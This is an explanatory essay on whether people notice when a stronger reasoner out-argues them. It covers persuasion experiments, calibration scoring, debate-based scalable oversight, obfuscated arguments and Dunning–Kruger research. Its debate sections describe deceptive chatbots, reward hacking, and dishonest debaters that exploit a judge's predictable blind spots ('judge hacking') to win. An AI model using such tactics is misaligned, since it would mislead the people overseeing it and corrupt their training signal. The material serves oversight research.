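# Can people tell when a stronger reasoner is out-arguing them?

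## What it means to be out-reasoned and to notice it

A person is out-reasoned when another party's greater skill or knowledge in argument leads them to a verdict, a belief or a deal, whether or not the result is true or fair. Lawyers do this to jurors, dealers do it to buyers, and good teachers do it to pupils who have the wrong idea. AI systems now do it too, in conversations with hundreds of millions of people. Psychologists have long studied how people respond to persuasion and how well they judge their own knowledge. AI safety researchers have become interested more recently, because some of the main plans for supervising very capable AI depend on a person listening to its arguments and deciding what to believe. Here, the stronger agent is the person or AI system that reliably does better than the other party at the task under discussion, and the judge is the person or model that hears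 the arguments and gives the verdict.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked undergraduates at an American university whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe floating in the pool takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the water. Only 19% of students in a trial run got it right. In the experiment itself, students discussed puzzles like this one for up to five minutes with "an advisor" and were told not to look anything up. The advisor was a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had given an answer to defend and permission to lie.

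Moving a rock from a floating canoe to the bottom of a pool lowers the water level. A chatbot assigned "up" can easily argue that a rock on the bottom takes up room and that the water it pushes aside has to go somewhere. That is true, but it leaves out the water that the loaded canoe was already pushing aside. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so a 26-kilogram lump of granite in the canoe accounts for 26 litres. On the bottom, the same lump displaces only its own volume, about 10 litres.

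Suppose a student first answers "down", hears the case for "up", and switches. She might notice any of four things:

- that the chatbot knows far more physics than she does;
- that her own view has moved in the last five minutes;
- that the argument is slanted or flawed;
- that her own verdict is unreliable, since on puzzles of this kind she is wrong about as often as she is right.

### How the four come apart

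The chatbot's ability is the easiest of these to notice, but noticing it does little to help the user. If anything, it is a reason to defer, since someone who defers to an abler adviser will usually be right, and will be wrong only when the adviser errs or means to mislead. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts from arguments that users could not have produced themselves. A user cannot tell from reading such an argument whether to accept its conclusion. Asking the system to explain itself may not help either, because an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the system arrived at its answer.

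A person can also see that something is wrong and follow anyway. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, one group of students used a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and they learned the right answer each time. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they had adopted its answer on 61% of the final trials. The final puzzle was one the student felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students also couldn't tell why the chatbot was so often wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. Even a person who spots a bad argument may therefore not realize that it is meant to deceive them.

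People can know about a hidden tactic and still be swayed by it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as less persuasive once they learned that it had been adapting to their physiological signals, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. Everyone learned of the tactic at the same point in the session, so the order of events may partly explain the lower ratings. Conversely, one "just-in-time" intervention in *AI Watchdog* (2026) made users comply less often with manipulative chatbots but did not measurably increase the number who flagged the manipulation or later reported awareness of it.

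People can doubt their own verdict without seeing a flaw in any argument. A juror who finds two opposing experts equally convincing has good reason to distrust whatever she decides, even though she can't fault either of them. More often, people don't doubt their verdict when they should. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong before they had heard from any adviser, so people can be confidently wrong without anyone having persuaded them. The researchers had picked puzzles that people tend to get wrong, so we shouldn't expect the same error rate on everyday questions.

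Being out-reasoned is no harm in itself. Most students in the trial run thought the water would rise. A chatbot that talks such a student round to "down" leaves her with a true belief she might never have reached alone, whether or not she notices how it happened. The trouble starts when an arguer wins as easily with false answers as with true ones. The truth advantage is the extra success an arguer has when defending a true answer instead of a false one. Suppose a puzzle has two possible answers and a coin decides which one the arguer defends. The judge ends up right if she accepts a true answer or rejects a false one, so that

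accuracy = ½ + ½ (T − F)

where T is the share of cases the arguer wins when defending the truth and F the share it wins when defending a falsehood. An arguer who wins 90% of the time with the truth and 80% of the time without it leaves the judge right in 55% of cases. She will have come away persuaded in 85% of them.

### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers can test whether people recognise ability by asking them to rate the other party and comparing the ratings with that party's record. It is harder to test whether people notice that their own view has changed. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) explain that asking them directly is a weak method, because nobody can report a change accurately without accurately remembering their earlier view. They recorded students' beliefs, on a nine-point scale, about whether spanking is an effective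 way to discipline a child. Weeks later the students read a one-sided text on the subject, gave their current belief, and then tried to recall their answer from the start of the semester.

A student who marks 2 in September and 5 after reading has noticed the change if they remember marking 2, but not if they remember marking 5. Wolfe and Williams found that students' recollections drifted towards their current beliefs, as Goethals and Reckman had found in 1973 with high-school students' attitudes to bussing for racial integration. Because people also forget their earlier answers, the method needs a comparison group, so Wolfe and Williams gave some students a text that agreed with their beliefs.

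Studies of slanted arguments usually measure a detection rate, the share of people who report an influence that was there. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book while the shopping system secretly promoted a random fifth of the titles, the sponsored books. They then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, towards which books. When a chatbot actively pushed the sponsored books, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of 17.9%.

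A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of people who report an influence that was not there. If 22% of shoppers complain when the chatbot pushes and 22% complain when it doesn't, the complaints are not evidence of detection. The closest thing to a baseline in the study by Salvi and colleagues is two groups who saw the sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions. The results imply that roughly one in ten of them reported bias. That is not a pure false-alarm rate, since putting a book first is itself mild steering. But those who reported bias named sponsored books only 24.4% and 37.6% of the time in the two groups, against 20% for guessing. The 80.1% in the other group therefore looks like real detection by a minority.

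The wording and timing of the question matter too, because asking "were you manipulated?" plants the idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) asked participants to say in their own words what the AI assistant had been trying to achieve, and only then revealed its hidden incentive. Participants rated the advice before and after the reveal. A large drop in the rating would mean the incentive mattered to them and they had missed it.

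### Confidence against the right answer

To test whether people know that their own verdicts are unreliable, researchers need questions with known right answers. The judge gives many verdicts, each with a probability that it is right, and the researchers score those probabilities against the answers. A single self-rating is not enough. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of people who rate their own memory from 1 to 10. Someone with a poor memory who rates it highly may be reluctant to admit the weakness or may be unaware of it, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

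Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. A well-calibrated judge is right on 70% of the verdicts she gives at 70% confidence. Resolution is how much more confident a judge is when she is right than when she is wrong. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls this quantity discrimination and defines it as average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on incorrect ones. A judge who says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no resolution.

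The Brier score puts both into one number. It is the average of (f − c)², where f is the stated probability and c is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 50 of them are right. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.41. If she had said 50% each time, every verdict would have added 0.25, and her average would have been 0.25. A confident judge can therefore easily score worse than one who admits to knowing nothing.

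Fleming and Lau also set out a way of splitting the score, which comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = O + C − R

O equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of verdicts that were right, so it depends only on how often the judge was right. C, the calibration error, is the squared gap between each confidence level and the share of verdicts that were right at that level, averaged over all verdicts. R, the squared form of resolution, is the squared gap between the share right at each level and p, averaged in the same way. It grows as the judge sorts her right and wrong verdicts into different confidence levels.

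| Judge | O | C | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% every time, right on 50 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Says 50% every time, right on 50 of 100 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 60% every time, right on 60 of 100 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Says 90% when right and 80% when wrong, right on 60 of 100 | 0.24 | 0.262 | 0.24 | 0.262 |

The judge in the bottom row is an example from Fleming and Lau. She is badly overconfident and scores slightly worse than the judge who says 60% every time, whose confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Yet her confidence would be more useful to a supervisor who knew her habits, because the supervisor could identify every one of her mistakes by picking out the verdicts she gave at 80%.

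### The size of the gap

How much a person notices may well depend on how far apart the two parties are, and the Elo rating puts a number on that. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American chess master, devised it for chess. The expected score counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player rated D points above the opponent, the formula in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

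Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The stronger player's expected score is 0.76 with a gap of 200 points, and 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, with a gap of 400. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports a result close to this in real games, where the stronger side scored 88.2% across 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points.

AI researchers have used Elo ratings to study oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who used Elo gaps between overseer and overseen in four games and found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. An Elo rating reflects only who wins, though, and a person who loses an argument to a falsehood usually has nothing like the final position on a chessboard to show them that they lost.

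### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot do or check unaided. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making better use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such methods in production.

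Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the leading candidate. Two equally able agents argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In consultancy, the comparison procedure, one agent argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. Zhang and colleagues observe that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The student with the canoe was in that position too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over a consultancy.

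Developers can use the judge's verdict as a reward in training, and the system then learns to do more of whatever won. If bad arguments win unnoticed, training will produce more of them. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing the task well. People cannot simply hand the checking to another AI system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "dependency trap," in which people want AI to help where expert human judgment is unreliable or scarce, but need human judgment to be confident that the AI remains reliable there.

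A supervisor already knows that the system is more capable than she is, since that is why the procedure exists. A judge who notices that her view has changed can go back and look for the step that changed it. The opposing debater is there to point out the flaw, and a judge who sees it can give the right verdict. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the possibility that once both sides argue beyond the judge's own powers of reasoning, she can no longer tell the truth from a sophisticated lie. The most useful thing she can still do is say which of her verdicts are guesses, so that developers can discard those and train on the rest. If she reports 90% confidence every time, developers can't tell her mistakes from her correct verdicts, and both go into the training data.

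## Theoretical arguments on whether a weaker judge can recognise the better reasoner

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a harder case, in which a novice listens to two apparent experts who contradict each other. She has no opinions of her own on the subject, or none she trusts enough to use, and she has to choose between them before she could become an expert herself. A juror hearing two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed is in this position, as is a person judging a debate between two AI systems.

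Goldman counts people as experts if they hold a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and know how to use it on new questions. The novice, he suggests, might have five kinds of evidence about which of the two to trust:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's;
- whether other experts agree with one of them;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including any credentials they hold;
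- signs of interest or bias;
- their track records.

### Winning the argument

A novice can check very little of an expert's argument. Much of it consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth she is not in a position to know. She is also badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. So she will rarely have what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, which means accepting a conclusion because she can see for herself that the premises are true and support it.

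A novice may have indirect argumentative justification for believing one expert over another. Suppose one engineer answers every point the other raises, while the other leaves several points unanswered. The novice can't tell whether the answers are good, but she can reason that someone who always has an answer probably knows the subject better and so is probably right. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority and treats it as an inconclusive sign of expertise.

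He also warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. How much the novice can infer from a win depends on how often the less informed side wins. If the better-informed engineer wins 80% of such exchanges, the odds are four to one that the winner knows more. If the less informed engineer hires a coach and wins half the time, she can't infer from a win which engineer knows more. If coaching raises his share of wins to 60%, the loser is more likely to be the better-informed engineer.

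In a debate between two copies of one AI system, the judge can't infer from a win which debater is the expert, even without a coach, because the copies know the same things and argue equally well. A win is useful evidence only if the true answer is easier to defend. The judge therefore depends entirely on this truth advantage, and being good at spotting experts won't help her.

### Other experts, motives and track records

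A novice who can't follow the argument can ask how many other experts take each side. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to show that agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Say expert X endorses a claim H, and then expert Y endorses it too. Y's endorsement adds something only if

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H and H is true) > P(Y endorses H | X endorses H and H is false)

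For expert Y's agreement with expert X to give a novice more evidence, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose the novice starts at 50%, and each expert endorses true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. X's endorsement takes her to 80%. If Y reached the same view independently, she should move to 94%. If Y endorses whatever X endorses, she should stay at 80%, no matter how many others follow X in the same way.

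Motives are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see, because the other experts she might consult have it too.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can check an expert's answers to questions she couldn't have answered herself, because some questions that are hard at one time become easy later. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some way of knowing, even if the novice has no idea what it is. The same goes for a doctor who keeps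 curing people by picking one medicine out of tens of thousands, since luck is a poor explanation when there are so many wrong choices. Once the novice has found a few experts like this, she can extend her trust to the people they have trained or vouched for.

### Does it take an expert to pick an expert?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a novice would need expertise to apply these tests in the cases where she most needs them. Smooth answers show familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill, so he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. To rebut climate sceptics who call the scientific consensus groupthink, a novice would have to know how far climate scientists ought to rely on each other's work. Some reliance is healthy, since nobody can redo everyone else's measurements,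 but only an insider can tell when it has gone too far. Both sides in a lasting dispute can also produce people with excellent credentials, and each can accuse the other of financial bias.

Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement on a question in someone else's field. If we shouldn't rely on a virologist to decide whether the benefits of lockdowns outweighed the costs, we should rely even less on a novice. He thinks people use Goldman's tests only to extend trust they already have. People who trust the major universities will trust their professors, and people who distrust the universities will follow the same rule and not trust them.

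Levy's argument about track records is persuasive for public controversies, but it depends heavily on which controversies last. Levy accepts that some track records are easy to read, and adds that disputes with this feature tend not to last because people have already used the record to settle them. The test fails in the disputes that remain, but that doesn't show that it fails in general. The developers of an AI system can ask it thousands of questions whose answers they already know or will soon find out, and score its answers themselves. Nobody can do that with the two sides of the climate debate. A supervisor with such a record has grounds for trusting the system that don't depend on first trusting some other authority.

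Still, a system's track record covers only questions that somebody could check, and supervisors need help with the ones that nobody can. A high score on checkable questions is weak evidence of how the system answers the others if it can tell them apart and answers them differently. Levy gives the example of a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

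### When nobody keeps score

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that a weaker party can predict that a stronger one will win without being able to predict how. If you could predict every move a much better chess player would make, you could play just as well by making those moves yourself. You therefore can't predict every move, but you can be very confident that you will lose, even if you understand none of your opponent's plans.

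The argument works because the rules of chess determine who has won, whatever the players say. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make a similar point about Go. An amateur who watches two professionals play a single game can guess that the winner is the better player, even though she can't evaluate the moves.

Often the only visible result of an argument is the judge's verdict. The judge can predict that a much stronger agent will probably persuade her, but that may be so whether its answer is true or false. If she knows beforehand that she will be persuaded either way, she can't treat being persuaded as evidence. By Bayes' rule, she should then return to what she believed before the conversation, which makes the conversation pointless even when the agent is honest.

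A weaker judge would be better off if the argument could end in a result as plain as the final score in a game of Go. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that a two-player game with a winner and a loser can itself serve as a debate about who wins. Debate is an attempt to settle other questions in the same way.

### How debate narrows a dispute

In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which agent gave her the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. Both may choose the same answer, so the rules don't force either to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, each agent will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. They say that only experiments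 can show whether lying is harder in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind after every statement and feel certain each time, so the debate continues until one agent sees nothing more it could say to change her mind, and resigns. Her confidence along the way matters much less than whether an opponent who knows as much as the winner has run out of objections.

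The full case for Alaska would include every objection to it, every answer to each objection and so on, branching like the possible continuations of a game. No judge could read this whole game tree. A debate follows a single path through it, and the path is informative because each agent steers towards the weakest point in the other's case. If Bob argues as well as anyone could and still loses, Alice's claim has no flaw.

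Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H that says whether a simple statement is true and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class called P. If one agent can hand it evidence, it can settle the questions in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check, like a completed sudoku. With two agents, Alice's statement x has to survive every reply y that Bob could make to it, so the answer to question q is yes if

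there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. This class includes finding perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which the best possible play leads to the right answer.

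The theorem is illustrated by counting prime numbers. In a very small case, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Under the rules, she must split her total into two halves, and Bob says which half is wrong.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | Where Bob says the error is |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
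| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the total above it, and then that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. A false total must have at least one false part, so Bob can keep choosing a false part until the claim is small enough for the judge to check. If Alice had said six, all of her parts could have been true and Bob would have had nothing to attack. Each round halves the range, so a range of about a billion numbers takes only 30 rounds.

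This judge only has to add small numbers and recognise that 15 isn't prime. She doesn't have to know which agent is the better mathematician, or notice that Alice is misleading her or that her own opinion has changed. If real debates worked like this, it would matter much less that people are bad at noticing when someone is out-arguing them, because the verdict wouldn't depend on their noticing.

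### What the theorem takes for granted

Irving and colleagues discuss many of the ways real debates differ from the prime-counting game. The agents have to be about equally strong, or Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute. Developers can match the agents' strength by having a system debate a copy of itself.

The judge also has to follow the unusual rule that an agent loses if its opponent exposes one flaw, even if several of its other points still stand. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one will go on believing the moving one. The rule is even less natural when neither agent performs perfectly, because catching one side in a lie doesn't prove that the other side's answer is true. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges did not have to vote automatically against a debater caught lying.

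A liar also does better if it can change its story. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two agents tried to convince an image classifier that a hidden picture showed different handwritten digits, by revealing six of its pixels. The honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar. In natural language, a debater can get a similar advantage by making a vague statement and deciding what it meant only after the opponent has attacked it. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in 2019, describes a remedy called cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent about what the opponent meant. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cross-examination extends debate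 in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to write out.

Some arguments don't divide as neatly as a count of primes. A historian may believe something because of twenty clues, each too weak to convince anyone alone. Irving and colleagues say that debate works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that they don't know whether it works in general. They suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated it.

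The last step may also contain words that the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They think that someone with basic mathematical knowledge could check the logic without knowing the terms, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about this. A sentence can look like a valid inference but contain a change of meaning that only a specialist would catch. The judge then needs the honest debater to explain the change in terms she understands, which may not be possible for every concept. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, and the theorem doesn't establish whether people are above it.

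### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorem also assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano showed in 2020 why this assumption matters. They ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions much like the canoe puzzle, and found that a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which both sides know contains a mistake that neither can find.

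Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. Both have run a fast test and know that it isn't. Alice claims that it is, arguing that no number in the lower half of the range of possible divisors divides it, and that none in the upper half does either. At least one of these claims must be false, but to know which, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of that size. He has to guess which half contains a factor, then guess again each time Alice splits the half he picked, and he would need to guess right hundreds of times in a row.

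The judge can't solve the problem by siding with whoever says that an argument has a flaw, because a dishonest Bob could say this about a sound argument. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, she sees a long argument and an opponent who insists that it's wrong but can't say where, so she might reason flawlessly from what she sees and still have no idea who is right.

One possible solution is doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. It requires debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. This leaves no unwritten steps in which to hide a flaw, but it loses much of debate's appeal, because debaters can no longer go straight to the disputed point and skip the rest. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works.

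*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two agents different jobs. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false part and only states the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

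In a simplified version of the 600-digit example, Alice divides the possible divisors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob knows that one range does, but not which, so he gives each of the 100 claims a 99% probability of being true. He should therefore expect one claim to be false, which is enough to make the argument fail. To defend it, Alice has to identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She can't do that reliably, because she doesn't know where the divisor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's.

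The protocol also makes an honest prover's task harder. Suppose that Alice has a sound argument with 100 steps, all of which must hold, and a dishonest Bob gives each step a 99% probability. Alice can truthfully object that every figure is too low, but only by one percentage point. Together, these small errors cast serious doubt on her conclusion. The proof therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the whole. A programmer could meet this condition by supplying enough overlapping tests that her case still holds if any one of them is in doubt. A long proof that a single bad line would ruin seems poorly suited to the protocol, unless the prover can find another way to present it.

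Where no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which is probably right for deciding what to reward in training. But a supervisor who sees a claim rejected can't tell whether it is false or true but lacking a stable argument. An error in the definition of stability also made the main theorem of an earlier preprint wrong, and three of the current paper's authors found and corrected it.

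### Judges with predictable mistakes

Prover-estimator debate still relies on human judgement for the small questions at the end. If the judge makes occasional random mistakes, developers can ask her again or ask several people. Mistakes she makes every time are more dangerous, because a debater can plan to exploit them.

Suppose a judge always takes 91 for a prime, as many people do at first glance. There are 31 primes below 128, but Alice says 32, counting 91 as one of them. Bob knows what she has done. The range is halved in each round, and he challenges the half that contains 91 until only 91 is left and the judge rules for Alice. Bob loses without making a mistake, because Alice chose where to put the lie and he had to challenge it there. In an ordinary debate he could add that 91 is 7 × 13, so a liar would need to exploit a mistake by the judge that another sentence or two can't correct.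 Irving and colleagues name a plausible candidate, belief bias, which is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues examined this problem in 2026 under the name judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They also argued that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could lead her to, not just on average. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims, always the same ones, and a liar who knows her well can choose among 500 claims on which to end the debate. The chance that at least one of the 500 will fool her is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A judge who scores 99% on a test of randomly chosen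 claims could therefore be fooled by this liar in nearly every debate.

A liar has to find such weak spots first, but training gives it many chances to do so. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with an AI judge, describes hacking the judge as the default outcome with current models unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries as a defence. If five judges each have a 1% error rate but unrelated blind spots, the chance that a given claim fools at least three of them is about 1 in 100,000. The liar's chance of finding such a claim among 500 drops from 99.3% with one judge to about 0.5%. If the judges have identical blind spots, the chance stays at 99.3% however many are added. Goldman makes the same point about expert opinions with his example of a guru and his followers.

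How well juries work therefore depends on how much their members' mistakes overlap. Copies of one AI model make many of the same mistakes, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that shared errors mattered more than the size of such juries. People from different backgrounds presumably share fewer mistakes, though some biases are common to nearly everyone. Carro and colleagues got their best results from human groups by giving confident judges' votes more weight. Developers can measure how much judges' mistakes overlap only on questions with known answers, but a liar can also look for shared blind spots on questions that nobody has thought to test.

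Juries also multiply the time people spend judging. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have analysed how much human oversight a debate needs, which they call debate query complexity. In the prime-counting game, the judge only has to do 30 additions and check one number for a range of about a billion numbers. But developers may need a great many debates to train a system, and even short debates take a lot of people's time if five people have to judge every one.

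Irving and colleagues propose training a second model to predict what human judges would say and letting it decide most debates. They think this model could be weaker than the debaters, since they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. But a model that learns from people's verdicts will tend to learn their blind spots too, and may well add some of its own. The debaters can also try out arguments on it far more often than on any person.

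## Experiments between people on recognising ability and noticing a changed mind

Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes work out which of two experts to trust, while Levy thinks the novice would already need to be an expert to do so. Psychologists have run many experiments that bear on this disagreement. Most use tasks with known answers, such as grammar tests or judging which of two boxes contains more dots, so the researchers know who is better and can check whether the participants know it too. A smaller group tests whether people notice that their own view has changed.

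### Marking a better test than your own

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that the skills people need to do a task well are often the ones they need to tell whether anybody has done it well. For example, someone who thinks "between you and I" is correct will write it themselves and mark it right in another person's work.

Researchers gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later they invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter, and gave each of them five tests completed by other students. The scores on these five tests had the same average and spread as those of the whole group, which the students knew. They then estimated how many questions each test-taker had got right.

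Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between the marks each student gave and the true scores, where 1 means a perfect match in relative terms and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.66 in the top group and 0.37 in the bottom group. On a typical test, the top group's marks were off by a little under two questions and the bottom group's by about three and a half. So the weaker students could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, but not nearly as well as the top group could.

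The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. Those in the bottom group had scored at about the 10th percentile but had put themselves at the 61st. Most of the tests they had just read were better than theirs, yet they didn't lower their estimates. The top students had scored at the 89th percentile but had guessed the 70th, and they raised their estimates. Kruger and Dunning think the top students had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did, until they read the other students' tests.

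A weak student could fail to recognise a strong one if she marked tests by comparing them with her own answers. If she had nine of the 20 questions right, she would mark eleven answers on a perfect test wrong. She also couldn't give anyone a higher score than she would give herself. Real students do better because they know that some of their answers were guesses. Dunning later called the problem of recognising greater knowledge the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and argued that people find it easier to spot someone who knows less than they do than someone who knows more.

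Nobody in the grammar experiment explained their answers. In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles. In each puzzle, students saw four cards and a rule, such as "if the card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other", and had to say which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule. The bottom quarter of students solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then read a short training packet on testing rules like this, while the other half did something unrelated.

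Afterwards the students went through their own answers and said which were right. Bottom-quarter students who had read the packet judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, against 3.5 for those who hadn't. The packet readers also cut their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0. A few minutes of teaching was enough to show them their mistakes, which is encouraging if we hope an honest debater can teach a judge what she needs to know. But the packet taught a correct method, and Kruger and Dunning didn't test whether a well-written packet teaching a wrong method would have been just as convincing.

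### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

In the Dunning–Kruger effect, the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. According to *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, the critics Krueger and Mueller attribute it to regression to the mean. A test score depends partly on luck, so people who score in the bottom quarter have, on average, been unlucky. Their self-estimates can look inflated even if they match their usual performance. Defenders of the effect cite the marking and training experiments, and later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008), as evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation.

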